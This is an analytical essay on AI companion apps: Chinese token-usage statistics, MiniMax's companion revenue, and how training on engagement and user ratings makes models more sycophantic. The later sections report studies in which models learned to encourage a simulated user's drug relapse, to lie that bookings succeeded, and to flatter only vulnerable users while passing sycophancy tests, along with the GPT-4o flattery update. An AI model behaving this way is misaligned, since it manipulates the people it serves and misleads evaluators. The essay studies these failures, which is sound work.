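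Officials have publicised token use more than any other quantity. CnTechPost's *China's 2025 AI token usage hits 21.1 quadrillion amid exponential growth* (2026) reports National Data Administration figures showing that daily use rose from about 1 trillion tokens at the start of 2025 to 100 trillion at the end, and passed 140 trillion in March 2026. Liu Liehong, who heads the agency, called token usage a key indicator of the industry's ability to create value. According to TechNode's *China authority says daily AI token usage exceeds 140 trillion in March* (2026), a deputy head of the National Bureau of Statistics cited the March figure at a briefing that also covered industrial output. TechNode reports that the count had passed 500 trillion by June, but doesn't say who made it.

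The March figure works out at about 100,000 tokens a day for every person in China, roughly the length of a novel, which is too much to come from chatting alone. TechNode's *China's daily AI token calls reach 140 trillion* (2026) links the growth to AI agents, which may call a model many times for one instruction. A national token count is therefore a very poor measure of companionship.

Token volume doesn't measure spending. According to the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology's July 2026 report on AI and consumption, the cost of processing a token fell by more than 90 per cent between 2025 and the first half of 2026. If prices fell by 90 per cent while volume rose fivefold, spending on tokens would halve.

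The academy nevertheless lists "token consumption" first among its examples of direct spending on AI, ahead of smart assistants and self-driving. It also borrows a model from psychology in which a stimulus affects a person's thoughts and feelings and produces a response. The responses it lists are observable, including purchases, clicks, shares and how long someone stays, and a company can count them far more easily than feelings. The report gives no national total for tokens, users or minutes. Minutes would come closest to showing how much of people's evenings companions take up, but none of these official statistics includes them.

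### Two services that help people equally

Imagine two companion apps, Linger and Brief, that each have a million users and benefit them equally. The average user spends 90 minutes a day on Linger and 15 minutes a day on Brief.

To compare them, assume each minute of conversation contains 200 tokens. A chat model normally processes the earlier conversation again before each reply, so the total number of tokens processed grows much faster than the conversation. With one exchange a minute in a single sitting, Brief processes 24,000 tokens per user and Linger 819,000. Companies often shorten or store the earlier text to save money, which would narrow the gap. For revenue, assume either that 100,000 users of each app pay 30 yuan a month or that every user pays 0.01 yuan a minute.

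| Measure | Linger | Brief |
|---|---|---|
| Users (adoption) | 1 million | 1 million |
| Devices placed, if each user has one | 1 million | 1 million |
| Minutes a day | 90 million | 15 million |
| Tokens a day, new text only | 18 billion | 3 billion |
| Tokens a day, with earlier text processed again | 819 billion | 24 billion |
| Yearly sales at a flat fee | 36 million yuan | 36 million yuan |
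| Yearly sales at a price per minute | 329 million yuan | 55 million yuan |
| UN optional account, if the app is free | Higher | Lower |
| GDP-B | Could be higher or lower than Brief's | Could be higher or lower than Linger's |

An official who looks only at adoption or devices can't tell the apps apart. Linger scores much higher on minutes and tokens. Its sales are higher only if revenue rises with use, as it would with per-message charges or advertisements shown throughout a conversation. At a flat fee, Linger is less profitable because it pays for more tokens and earns no more, unless the extra time people spend on it makes them less likely to cancel. GDP follows sales, because subscriptions count as household consumption at the price people pay.

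The GDP-B result depends on how people judge their own situation. Users who value both apps equally would want the same payment to give up either. Users who resent losing 90 minutes a day might want less for Linger, but any who have become reliant on it may want much more.

The example also shows that a companion app adds little to the national token count. Even at 819 billion tokens a day, Linger would make up about 0.6 per cent of the March total, and Brief about 0.02 per cent. An official who wanted to raise that total would gain more by courting companies that run AI agents. The difference between the two apps would matter much more to a small district with its own token goal, or to an investor comparing them.

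### Goodhart's law

In 1975 the British economist Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy, observed that a statistical pattern tends to break down once the authorities use it for control. People usually quote Goodhart's law in the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

At first, minutes of use may be a reasonable guide to whether Brief helps people, because those who find it useful come back and those who don't delete it. Then the company starts paying its product team a bonus for increasing them. The team could improve the advice, which is slow and difficult, or it could have the character end every reply with a question or sound hurt when the user says goodnight. If the average session rises from 15 minutes to 25 because the character sounds hurt, the company has hit its target, but users have gained nothing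 and minutes are no longer a reliable guide to whether Brief helps them.

This can happen only if someone gains from raising the number and can raise it without serving its purpose. Governments create the first condition whenever they tie money or praise to a figure. The second depends on the figure they choose. A target for devices sold would probably lead people to buy cheap talking toys that go unused, which wastes money but makes hardly anyone reliant. A target for tokens would encourage wasteful computing. Of the quantities in the table, minutes are the one a company could raise most directly by making people need its product. It could also raise spending this way if the price depends on use.

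### From a national goal to a training reward

A national growth goal could change how an AI companion flatters its users, but only indirectly. A local official would have to adopt the goal and pay companies to help meet it. A company would then have to set a usage target in response, and its engineers would have to reward the model during training for meeting that target.

There is good evidence that local officials take up national AI goals. Chongqing brought the 70 per cent goal forward by a year. *Beijing's AI Sector Attracts Over 95 Billion Yuan in Financing* (2026), an announcement by the Beijing municipal government, publicised the 382 million monthly users of Doubao, ByteDance's chatbot, and its 180 trillion tokens a day alongside the city's investment figures. *Beijing's First Token Factory Reaches Daily Capacity of 1.4 Trillion Tokens* (2026), also from the municipal government,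 reports that one of the city's development areas has built a "token factory", a computing centre with a long-term goal of 10 trillion tokens a day. So at least one local project has a numerical goal for AI output, but that goal is for computing capacity and does not favour AI companions over coding tools.

The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology describes central grants, begun in September 2025, for pilot cities that try out new kinds of consumption, including with AI. The 2026 trade-in programme covers smart watches and smart glasses, and a fund for service industries, now extended to 2028, has AI in consumption as a core purpose. Geopolitechs expects the effect of the AI Plus Consumption Opinions to depend largely on the scale of such subsidies and on how far local governments take part. The academy doesn't say that any of this money depends on minutes of use, or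 how the ministries will judge the pilot cities. The standard they use could matter a good deal, because a city judged on active users rather than sales would look for apps that people open every day.

The claim that a subsidy would lead a company to set a target for use is an inference, since a grant for each robot sold pays nothing extra for conversation. The academy advises manufacturers to combine products with AI services to increase "user stickiness", which is close to recommending that they pursue retention. But its example is a maker of bathroom fittings that adjust to the user's habits, so it is hard to read this as advice to make lonely people dependent.

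The last step, turning a company's target into a training reward, is technically simple, because a developer can train a reward model on any outcome it records, including whether the user sent another message. Experiments are needed to show how such a reward affects a model's character. It is again an inference that a company would choose this reward because of a government's growth goal, and the evidence for the earlier steps doesn't make this choice much more likely.

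### Would companies do it anyway?

A sceptic could accept all of this and still doubt that policy matters. Replika and Character.AI are American products, and no government gave either company a target for companionship. Companies that depend on subscriptions or advertising already want people to come back, and their investors look at the same usage figures that an official might. If commercial pressure alone is enough to cause the flattery, removing the growth target would not reduce it.

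This is probably right about where the pressure to flatter begins, but policy could still increase the number of people exposed to it. Suppose 3 per cent of a companion's users become reliant. If subsidies raise its users from one million to two million, the number of reliant people rises from 30,000 to 60,000, even though the model's character hasn't changed. Subsidies for old people and children could also bring companions to people whom companies would otherwise find too expensive to reach.

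Public money might even weaken the pressure. For example, South Korean local governments supply robots, and their funding could have this effect if they ask for evidence that users are seeing more of their families.

Researchers could test the objection in the pilot cities if companies shared their usage data. If the policy itself makes companions harder to stop using, minutes per user should rise faster in those cities than in similar cities that receive no grant. If it only helps companies sell more, the number of users should rise while minutes per user stay about the same.

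## How do companion apps earn money, and which numbers guide them?

Companion apps mostly earn money from subscriptions, in-app purchases and advertising. With subscriptions, a company earns more when customers stay another month, while with advertising it can earn more for every extra minute they spend in the app. How much a company gains from users' reliance therefore depends partly on how it makes money.

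Some of the best evidence comes from MiniMax, a Shanghai AI company that listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026 and had to publish detailed accounts. Its companion app is called Xingye in China and Talkie abroad. Users talk by text or voice with characters that they or other people have created. MiniMax calls the app an entertainment platform, and it includes scripted stories as well as open conversation. The company also sells a video generator called Hailuo AI, a few smaller consumer products, and access to its models for businesses, so its company-wide totals are a poor measure of the companion business.

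### What Talkie and Xingye earn

In its prospectus, the document it published for investors before listing, MiniMax gives separate figures for Talkie and Xingye.

| Talkie and Xingye only | 2023 | 2024 | Jan–Sep 2024 | Jan–Sep 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average monthly users | 2.9 million | 14.7 million | 12.4 million | 20.1 million |
| Paying users | 120,000 | 586,000 | 489,000 | 1.39 million |
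| Spending per paying user | $6 | $8 | $7 | $5 |
| Subscriptions | $0.6 million | $4.0 million | $2.9 million | $6.6 million |
| In-app purchases | $0.2 million | $0.9 million | $0.7 million | $1.0 million |
| Advertising | none | $14.6 million | $9.9 million | $11.2 million |
| Total revenue | $0.8 million | $19.5 million | $13.5 million | $18.8 million |

The revenue figures come from MiniMax's accounts, though those for the first nine months of 2024 are unaudited. The user numbers are the company's own counts of devices and accounts, so a person with two phones can appear twice.

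Advertising brought in 60 per cent of revenue in the first nine months of 2025, subscriptions 35 per cent and in-app purchases 5 per cent. The balance is shifting towards subscriptions, which more than doubled in a year while advertising grew by 13 per cent.

The app gained 51 million new devices in those nine months, so the 1.39 million people who paid were under 3 per cent of everyone who used it. They spent about $5 each over the period, little more than the price of one month's subscription at 30 yuan. Across all monthly users, revenue averaged about 10 cents per user per month.

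Monthly users rose by 62 per cent between the two nine-month periods, but all of that growth had happened by the end of 2024. The averages in the table imply about 21.6 million monthly users in the last quarter of 2024, slightly more than in 2025. If the app was gaining 5.7 million new devices a month without growing, a similar number, more than a quarter of its monthly users, must have dropped out each month. The estimate is rough because some people change phones or reinstall the app.

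MiniMax says retention has improved, and its evidence is that the number of new users fell by less than its marketing budget. But that comparison doesn't measure how many users stay.

The prospectus also cites a research firm, CIC, which found that users spend an average of more than 70 minutes a day on these apps. This average probably includes only people who open the app on a given day. If so, the figures are consistent, because most people who try the app soon stop using it, and those who continue spend over an hour on it on the days they use it.

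### What MiniMax tells investors about engagement

MiniMax expects its advertising income to keep contributing as its "user base and engagement levels expand". Its list of key operating data covers registered, new, monthly and paying users, and spending per paying user, but not session length or retention. The company must still estimate how long paying users stay, because it spreads the revenue from lasting virtual items over that period, according to its *Financial Information*.

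Subscribers get characters with better memory, faster replies and more chances to regenerate a reply they don't like. MiniMax says memory helps users form a personal bond with a character. Regeneration is more directly connected to flattery. On Friday, the man could reject the reply telling him to go to dinner and keep regenerating until the character agreed that he should stay home. If a developer then trained the model on the replies users kept, the model would learn to agree the first time.

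MiniMax warns investors of possible "undue emotional dependence", particularly among minors and other vulnerable people. It lists this risk under "adverse user behaviours and misuse", which attributes it to users rather than to the product's design. It notes that people have sued other AI companies over self-harm and suicide, and that regulators or app stores could respond with suspensions, age limits or other measures that reduce engagement and revenue.

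So MiniMax has a financial reason to prevent dependence that leads to lawsuits or bad publicity. It has less reason to worry about a contented adult who has dropped his friends, since he is unlikely to complain.

Apple removed MiniMax's app Talkie from its store in some countries from mid-December 2024 to mid-February 2025 without giving a reason, and MiniMax changed some of the app's features in the meantime. Average daily downloads fell by about 16,800, a small loss given that Talkie and Xingye together had been gaining about 330,000 new devices a day in the previous few months.

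MiniMax also says that its app reminds users during long sessions that they are talking to a virtual character, and that a youth mode closes the app from 10 p.m. to 6 a.m. The company is evidently willing to give up some usage time, at least among children. It described these safeguards before the Interim Measures came into force in July 2026.

### Character.AI, Replika and Zeta

The figures for other companion apps are older and less detailed. In 2025 Character.AI's chief executive put its monthly users at about 20 million, close to the number for Talkie and Xingye. That figure predates the company's decision to bar under-18s from open-ended chats that November.

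Reuters reported in March 2023 that Replika had about 2 million users, of whom 250,000 paid, according to company figures. That is one in eight, a far higher share than Talkie's. Replika relied mainly on subscriptions and reserved romantic relationships for paying users, so a user's attachment could lead directly to a sale.

The app tracker WiseApp estimated in mid-2025 that South Koreans spent more total time on Zeta, a character chat app from the Seoul company Scatter Lab, than on ChatGPT, although ChatGPT had several times as many users. Such trackers estimate usage from a sample of phones, so their exact figures can be wrong. They also provide little information about revenue.

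### How retention turns into money

Suppose a subscriber brings in $6 a month after costs, and 10 per cent of subscribers cancel each month. The average subscriber then stays for ten months and is worth $60 to the company. If only 5 per cent cancel each month, the average stay is twenty months and the value is $120. In general:

customer value = monthly margin ÷ monthly loss rate

The formula adds up the payments a company can expect from one customer. If 10 per cent of subscribers leave each month, the company collects $6 in the first month, has a 90 per cent chance of collecting it in the second, an 81 per cent chance in the third, and so on, and the expected total approaches $60. Of 1,000 subscribers who join together, about 280 are left after a year at a 10 per cent monthly loss rate, and about 540 at 5 per cent.

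Halving the customer loss rate is therefore worth as much as doubling the margin. Doubling the margin by raising the price would drive some customers away, but a more useful app, or a character that makes it harder to say goodbye, might halve cancellations at the same price.

The formula assumes that every customer is equally likely to leave, which is never quite true. Suppose 900 of the 1,000 subscribers cancel at a rate of 12 per cent a month, while the other 100 spend their evenings on the app and cancel at only 2 per cent. With the same $6 margin, the larger group is worth $45,000 in total and the smaller group $30,000, so a tenth of the customers provide 40 per cent of the value.

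Some people in that smaller group may stay because they like the app, not because they rely on it. But a product team that studied its most valuable customers would also be studying any reliant users, and could end up designing the app around those users' habits without intending harm.

Retention also matters more when new users are expensive to attract. In 2024 MiniMax spent $87.0 million on selling and distribution, about 83 cents for each new user of its consumer products. That year Talkie and Xingye earned 23 cents per new user. Some of the spending promoted other products, so the comparison is imperfect, but it suggests that few new users brought in enough revenue within the year to cover the cost of attracting them. MiniMax cut this spending to $51.9 million in 2025, according to its *Annual Report 2025*, which makes it more dependent on keeping the users it already has.

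### What a heavy user costs

Each reply uses computing power, which gives the company a reason to limit conversation. Computing for replies and other output made up more than 90 per cent of MiniMax's cost of sales in the years before it listed. In the first nine months of 2025, cost of sales, which excludes research, marketing and administration, was 77 per cent of its revenue.

MiniMax's consumer products had a much lower gross margin than the company as a whole. 前沿哨所's *MiniMax IPO Filing Deep Dive* (2025), a blog post about the prospectus, puts it at 4.7 per cent, against 69.4 per cent for services to businesses. The two figures are consistent with the company's overall margin. The consumer figure includes video, which needs far more computing than text, so Talkie's own margin could be higher.

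MiniMax's list prices suggest roughly what it costs to serve one user. In late 2025, it charged businesses about $0.30 per million input tokens and $1.20 per million output tokens for its M2 model. Talkie and Xingye use a related model, M2-her. At M2's prices, generating a 100-token reply from 4,000 tokens of earlier conversation would cost about 0.13 cents.

Suppose two subscribers each pay $10 a month, of which the company keeps $7 after the app store's share. One sends 30 messages a day, which cost the company $1.19 a month, leaving it almost $6. The other sends 300 a day, which cost $11.88, so the company loses almost $5 every month that user stays subscribed. On a flat subscription, the most profitable customer uses the app just enough to keep paying for it.

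The company could limit messages, switch heavy users to a cheaper model, or sell them a more expensive plan. Only a message limit is likely to reduce their use, and imposing one suddenly could distress someone who depends on the app.

Cheaper computing also weakens this restraint. The heavy subscriber in the example would cost $1.19 a month to serve, and become profitable, if token costs fell by 90 per cent, as the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology reported. MiniMax's cost of sales still took up about 82 per cent of its revenue in the first half of 2026, leaving a gross margin of 17.9 per cent, according to its *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026).

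### Which ways of charging reward reliance

Reliance can raise revenue by leading a person to use the app for longer each day or to keep using it for more months. Which of these brings in more money depends on how the app charges.

| How the company charges | An extra minute of conversation | An extra month of use |
|---|---|---|
| Flat subscription | Costs money | Earns another fee |
| Advertising | Earns money if advertisements cover the computing | Earns more advertising |
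| Price per message or minute | Earns money | Earns money if the user keeps talking |
| Virtual gifts and other items | Costs money unless it leads to a purchase | Gives more chances to sell |
| Single payment for a device | Costs money if the company runs the model | Costs money if the company runs the model |

A company that charges by the message or minute has the most direct reason to keep the man home on Friday talking to the app, as long as it charges more than the computing costs.

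Advertising has a similar effect, with some limits. MiniMax records most of its advertising revenue when a user views or clicks on an advertisement, and it typically earns $2 to $10 per thousand views, or 0.2 to 1 cent per view. At the list prices above, one view pays for one to eight replies, so a long conversation with few advertisements could lose money.

At these rates, MiniMax would have had to show between 6 and 31 advertisements a month for each monthly user of Talkie and Xingye to earn $11.2 million. The average is higher among people who see advertisements, because subscribers don't get them and MiniMax describes them as appearing in Talkie rather than Xingye. The company controls how often advertisements appear, and it has avoided using them widely in its other products because they might put people off.

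With a flat subscription, the company earns nothing extra when a user stays home to chat for longer, but it still benefits if the user comes to rely on a character and feels unable to cancel. Someone who talks to a character for ten minutes every night and dreads losing it is cheap to serve and likely to keep paying for years.

In-app purchases depend more on how strongly users feel than on how long they talk. A user might buy the character a gift after a short, intense conversation but buy nothing during a long, dull one. A company that earns mainly from gifts therefore has a reason to make the character seem disappointed, grateful or jealous when that could prompt a purchase.

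A company that sells a device for a single payment gains the least from users' emotional reliance, unless it adds a subscription. It still benefits from good reviews and from customers who buy the next model.

MiniMax earns most of Talkie and Xingye's revenue from advertising, so it has a reason to want users to spend more time in the apps as well as to keep using them for more months. If subscription revenue continues to grow faster than advertising revenue, the incentive to increase time in the apps should weaken and the incentive to build long-term attachment should strengthen. Companies don't have to follow either incentive, and their financial accounts don't show how they train their models. Chai, another companion app company, has publicly described training its models to hold users' attention.

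### Companionship beside coding and enterprise AI

Talkie and Xingye's revenue grew by 39 per cent between the first nine months of 2024 and the same period of 2025. Over the same period, MiniMax's revenue from businesses and developers grew by 160 per cent, and Hailuo AI went from no revenue to $17.5 million. The companion app's share of total revenue fell from 64 per cent in 2024 to 35 per cent in the first nine months of 2025.

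In its later results, MiniMax combines revenue from Talkie and Xingye with revenue from its other consumer products. This consumer revenue was $53.1 million in 2025, out of a total of $79.0 million. In the first half of 2026 it reached $42.6 million, twice as much as a year earlier. But revenue from businesses and developers rose eightfold to $73.9 million, or 63 per cent of the total.

The companion app's share of the 2026 figure has to be estimated. If Talkie and Xingye earned the same amount per month as in the first nine months of 2025, they brought in about $12.5 million, or 11 per cent of the company's revenue. If they kept their earlier share of consumer revenue, they brought in about $21 million, or 18 per cent. On either estimate, the companion app went from most of MiniMax's business to a fairly small part of it in about two years, though its revenue probably didn't fall.

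MiniMax's management expected coding, office tools and the creation of video and other media to multiply token use ten to a hundred times in 2026, according to Zhu's *MiniMax revenue jumps 159% in first results since IPO* (2026). KrASIA's *MiniMax's ARR tops USD 150 million* (2026) reports that token use on the company's coding plan rose more than tenfold between December 2025 and February 2026. Neither article lists companionship among the company's growth areas.

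MiniMax hasn't abandoned it, though. It updated M2-her in late 2025 and advertised that the model ranked first in a test of 100-turn conversations. A model that does well on this test can sustain a long conversation, which might help a lonely user or keep him from leaving, depending on what the character says.

MiniMax's figures make companionship look like a weak source of national growth, although one company can't represent the whole industry and MiniMax may have turned to coding because it is good at it. MiniMax describes its advertising as part of Talkie, the version for users outside China. If all the advertising revenue comes from Talkie, Xingye cannot have earned more than $7.6 million in the first nine months of 2025, and it probably earned much less, since some of the subscriptions were also Talkie's. Other Chinese companies sell companion apps too, but it would take a great many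 apps of Xingye's size to raise consumer spending noticeably.

The app could still have a large effect on people. At 10 cents per user per month, a companion app can take up the evenings of very many people while adding almost nothing to GDP.

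## How does rewarding engagement change a model in training?

Rewarding engagement makes a model more likely to write whatever keeps people talking. If flattery keeps them talking, the model flatters more. Engagement can shape a model in three ways: a company can reward engagement directly, train the model on users' ratings, or make several versions and release the one people use most. The last method can produce a flattering model even if nobody trained it to flatter.

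### The standard result

A model that pursues reward without restraint tends to collapse into a narrow set of replies that happen to score well. Developers therefore subtract a penalty that grows as the model moves away from the one they started with. Training looks for the model with the highest value of

average reward − β × distance from the original model

The distance here is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. It is the logarithm of the ratio of each reply's new probability to its old one, averaged over the replies the new model gives. If training has changed nothing, the distance is zero.

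This problem has an exact solution, which *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), a paper that introduced a popular training method, derives in an appendix:

π(y|x) = π₀(y|x) × exp(r(x, y)/β) ÷ Z(x)

- x is the prompt, meaning everything the model has in front of it, including the conversation so far and any stored facts about the user.
- y is one possible reply.
- π₀(y|x) is the probability that the original model gives that reply, and π(y|x) is the probability after training.
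- r(x, y) is the reward for giving that reply to that prompt.
- β is the strength of the penalty.
- exp is the exponential function, so exp(2) is about 7.4.
- Z(x) is the sum of π₀(y|x) × exp(r(x, y)/β) over all possible replies. Dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to one.

The formula can be proved by rearranging the objective into β log Z(x) minus β times the distance between the new model and the model in the formula. Training can't change Z(x), which depends only on the original model and the reward, so the objective is highest when that distance is zero.

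*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) explains that β sets how much reward is needed to justify moving a given distance from the original model. The model barely changes when β is large and follows the reward closely when β is small.

### A worked example

Suppose the companion app can give the man only two replies on Friday, a candid one that sends him to dinner and a flattering one that keeps him home. The numbers in this example are invented. The original model gives the candid reply 60 per cent of the time and the flattering one 40 per cent. The candid reply scores 0.8 for quality and 0.4 for engagement, while the flattering reply scores 0.6 and 0.8. β is 0.1.

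If the company rewards only quality, the candid reply earns 0.2 more reward than the flattering one. Dividing by β gives 2, and exp(2) is about 7.4, so the odds in favour of the candid reply rise from 1.5 to 1 to about 11 to 1. The probability of the flattering reply falls to about 8 per cent.

If the company gives engagement half the weight, the candid reply earns 0.6 and the flattering one 0.7. The flattering reply now leads by 0.1, which multiplies its odds by exp(1), or about 2.7, and raises its share to about 64 per cent.

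| Weight on engagement | Reward for candid reply | Reward for flattering reply | Flattering replies after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 8% |
| 0.2 | 0.72 | 0.64 | 23% |
| One third | 0.67 | 0.67 | 40% |
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 64% |
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 97% |

The ranking reverses at a weight of one third, where the two rewards are equal and training leaves the model unchanged. Rewarding engagement also does some damage below that weight. At a weight of 0.2, training would reduce how often the model flatters from 40 per cent of the time to 23 per cent, but without the engagement score it would have reduced it to 8 per cent. The company might see the drop from 40 to 23 and conclude that the engagement score was harmless.

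The result also depends on β. With half the weight on engagement, the flattering reply's share is 42 per cent if β is 1 and 83 per cent if β is 0.05.

Real models choose among vastly more than two replies, and real training only approximates the formula.

### When training increases flattery

In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) use the same formula to work out when training makes a model more likely to endorse a user's false belief. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the usual name for training against a reward model built from people's choices. They prove that sycophancy rises exactly when agreeing replies tend to have higher values of exp(r/β) than correcting ones. If the training is gentle, this means that agreeing replies earn more reward on average.

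If the training is strong, a few exceptional replies can determine what the model learns. Suppose most flattering replies score slightly below candid ones, but one in a hundred is so gripping that it scores far above everything else. Gentle training would make flattery rarer, but strong training would make it more common because the model would learn to produce the gripping kind.

Shapira and colleagues then tested how often publicly available reward models favour agreement. They took factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer, generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each, and scored them all. The agreeing replies scored higher on average for roughly 30 to 40 per cent of the questions. Picking the highest-scoring of several replies increased sycophancy on those questions and reduced it on the rest. Reward models can therefore favour agreement even when a question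 has a right answer, which most conversations with a companion don't have.

The rise in flattery also depends on how often the original model flattered. If the original model in the example had flattered the man 1 per cent of the time, giving engagement half the weight would have raised that to only 2.7 per cent.

Models may acquire more of their sycophancy before preference training than researchers used to assume. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) ran three sycophancy tests on each of three models whose developers had released a copy from every stage of training. Training on people's preferences raised the score in only four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. Most of the sycophancy had appeared earlier. On the test of social sycophancy, for instance, OLMo 3 scored 53 per cent after pretraining, 84 per cent after fine-tuning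 on example conversations and 88 per cent after preference training.

This is good evidence against blaming preference training alone. Ibrahim and colleagues also made models more sycophantic by making the example replies warmer and changing nothing else. But Yang and colleagues studied published training recipes for general assistants, and none of this evidence covers what happens when a company rewards replies for keeping users. In the formula, Yang and colleagues' result mostly concerns π₀, which a small companion company inherits when it rents its model.

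### Rewarding continued conversation

The clearest case of a direct reward for engagement comes from Chai Research, whose app offers chatbots that act as friends, mentors or fictional characters. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes the method. The chatbot was GPT-J, a small model by current standards, which Chai fine-tuned on novels because training it on ordinary dialogue made it bland.

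The researchers automatically labelled 50 million excerpts from Chai users' conversations, each ending with a reply from the chatbot. In one version, a reply counted as engaging if the user sent at least two more messages. Under that rule, the reply that encourages the man to go to dinner would not count as engaging if he put down his phone and went.

They also tried labeling a reply as good if the user didn't press the button to regenerate it. The reward model then learned to predict these labels from the recent conversation.

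Irvine and colleagues had the chatbot write four replies at each turn, and the app showed the user the one that the reward model scored highest. This didn't change the chatbot's weights, and they called it a first step towards full training. It is a fair stand-in for training because Shapira and colleagues prove that such selection amplifies a trait under much the same condition as training does, which is that the trait must be common among the top-scoring replies.

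Chai tested a chatbot with each of three reward models against the same chatbot without one. The test ran for thirty days, with at least 10,000 new users in each group.

| What the reward model predicted | Change in conversation length | Change in 30-day retention |
|---|---|---|
| The user keeps talking | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user doesn't regenerate the reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

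The retention figures are relative, so if 10 of every 100 new users would have been active on day thirty anyway, about 13 would have been active with the best reward model. In other tests, the researchers lengthened conversations by up to 70 per cent.

The reward for continued conversation increased conversation length the most and retention the least. Each retention figure has a margin of error of about 4.5 points, so the difference between 12 and 25 per cent is probably real. A company that depends on advertising might therefore choose different labels from one that depends on subscriptions, and train a model with a different character.

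Irvine and colleagues didn't measure flattery or users' well-being, so it is unclear whether the regeneration label encouraged flattery, as MiniMax's regenerate option might. Better storytelling would also have raised all these numbers. The paper also seems unfinished, with an "X" in place of several results. It shows that a company can cheaply train a reward model to choose replies that hold people's attention, but it doesn't show what made those replies engaging.

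### Training on users' ratings

A rating seems safer than a message count, because the user has at least judged the reply, though only on the spot.

Meta tried rewarding engagement on a live product. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a reward model that predicts whether a user will give a reply a "Love" reaction. Giving this reward a moderate weight in training raised the rate of such reactions by 9.7 per cent, and a heavy weight raised it by 28 per cent. The biggest gains came in role-play, relationship support and companionship.

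The heavily weighted version also started ending conversations for no reason, presumably because people often react warmly to a goodbye. Chai's reward for continued talk would have penalized these endings. A company can therefore make conversations longer or shorter depending on which signal it rewards, but neither signal is a good guide to whether the man should go to dinner.

In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, a study from Meta, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) examined three public datasets of people's choices between replies. The preferred reply was more often the more validating one, but the margin was only 1.5 to 10.6 percentage points, and ties were the most common result. Some of that preference was justified because the user was right.

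The margins varied more when the user made a mistaken claim about morals or relationships. In Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on replies to their own messages, the more validating reply won by 23 points. In a collection designed to capture diverse values from five countries, it lost by 2 points.

Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the bias towards agreement is strongest when the person who wrote the message also rates the reply. The Chatbot Arena figure fits that idea. A third collection fits it less well. Its paid workers chose replies as if they had written the requests themselves, yet the margin for the same kind of mistaken claim was only 3 points. If the conjecture is right, companion apps are especially prone to this bias, since almost all their ratings come from people judging replies about their own lives.

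An AI judge can introduce a similar bias. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small model with an AI judge that rewarded values such as supportiveness and empathy, chosen because they seemed likely to favour agreement. The model agreed inappropriately about 3 percentage points more often than one whose judge gave those values less weight. The effect is modest, but a company that makes AI companions would naturally ask for supportiveness.

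### Flattering only the users who reward it

An average across users can hide large differences between them. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already had safety training, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models.

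In one setting, a user told an AI therapist about a harmful temptation, such as going back to drugs, and gave a thumbs-up if the model encouraged him to give in. Within a few rounds of training, the model learned to encourage him. In another setting, the model learned to tell people that a failed travel booking had gone through.

Realistically, not every user would reward such a therapist, so the researchers repeated the experiment with only 2 per cent of users doing so. The other 98 per cent rewarded sound advice. The model learned to encourage the 2 per cent and advise everyone else properly. It identified the 2 per cent from background details that implied they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. The result held when the researchers removed the hint of gullibility but left some other difference between the groups.

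The formula shows why the majority offered so little protection. The reward and the probabilities both depend on the prompt x, so training finds the best reply for each prompt separately. If x reveals which kind of user is talking, the 98 per cent who dislike flattery don't stop the model from learning to flatter the 2 per cent who like it.

Standard tests mostly did not detect the change. The trained models often scored no worse than the original on two sycophancy benchmarks, and the difference disappeared when only 2 per cent of users were susceptible. Adding ordinary safety data didn't help much, even when it made up three quarters of the training data. Using another model to filter out harmful conversations worked better in some settings, but in the booking setting the model stopped lying about bookings and began talking users out of their trips.

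The researchers designed these simulated users to be exploitable, and the conversations lasted one or two exchanges. The experiment shows what a model can learn if some users reward bad advice, but not how many real users reward it.

Companion apps store what people tell them, so they hold the sort of information that the model used. This information can affect a model's responses even without further training. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that placing a user's profile directly before their message raised inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points across 14 models.

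El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested whether similar side effects appear when models compete for an audience. Two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, wrote sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts. Twenty simulated readers chose between pairs of messages, and the researchers trained each model on the winning messages. Although the researchers had told the models to stay truthful, the share of messages with problems such as misrepresentation, disinformation or encouragement of harmful behaviour rose in 18 of 20 comparisons.

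Many of the rises were small. The most dramatic figure, a 189 per cent increase in disinformation in Qwen's posts, was a rise from 1.7 to 4.8 per cent of posts. Disinformation in Llama's posts fell from 7.8 to 5.5 per cent. In the one case that El and Zou checked, the gain in appeal carried over to people, who chose the trained Llama's sales text 56 per cent of the time.

The readers in this study picked only one message, so the results are little evidence of how a model would treat someone it talks to every night. The results do support the broader claim that training a model to win people over can make it less honest, though it doesn't always.

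### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-documented case in a real product is an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model went beyond compliments to "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions".

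OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with other changes, including to memory, that each looked useful alone. The company believes that together these changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The same thing happens in the worked example when weight moves from quality to engagement, although OpenAI hasn't published its weights or shown how much each change contributed.

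The Wall Street Journal's *Sam Altman’s Sprint to Correct OpenAI’s Direction and Fend Off Google* reports that OpenAI also trained GPT-4o on users' choices between pairs of replies, which ChatGPT showed them millions of times a day. Early versions that relied heavily on these choices didn't improve much on internal tests of science and reasoning, presumably because people were choosing largely on manner.

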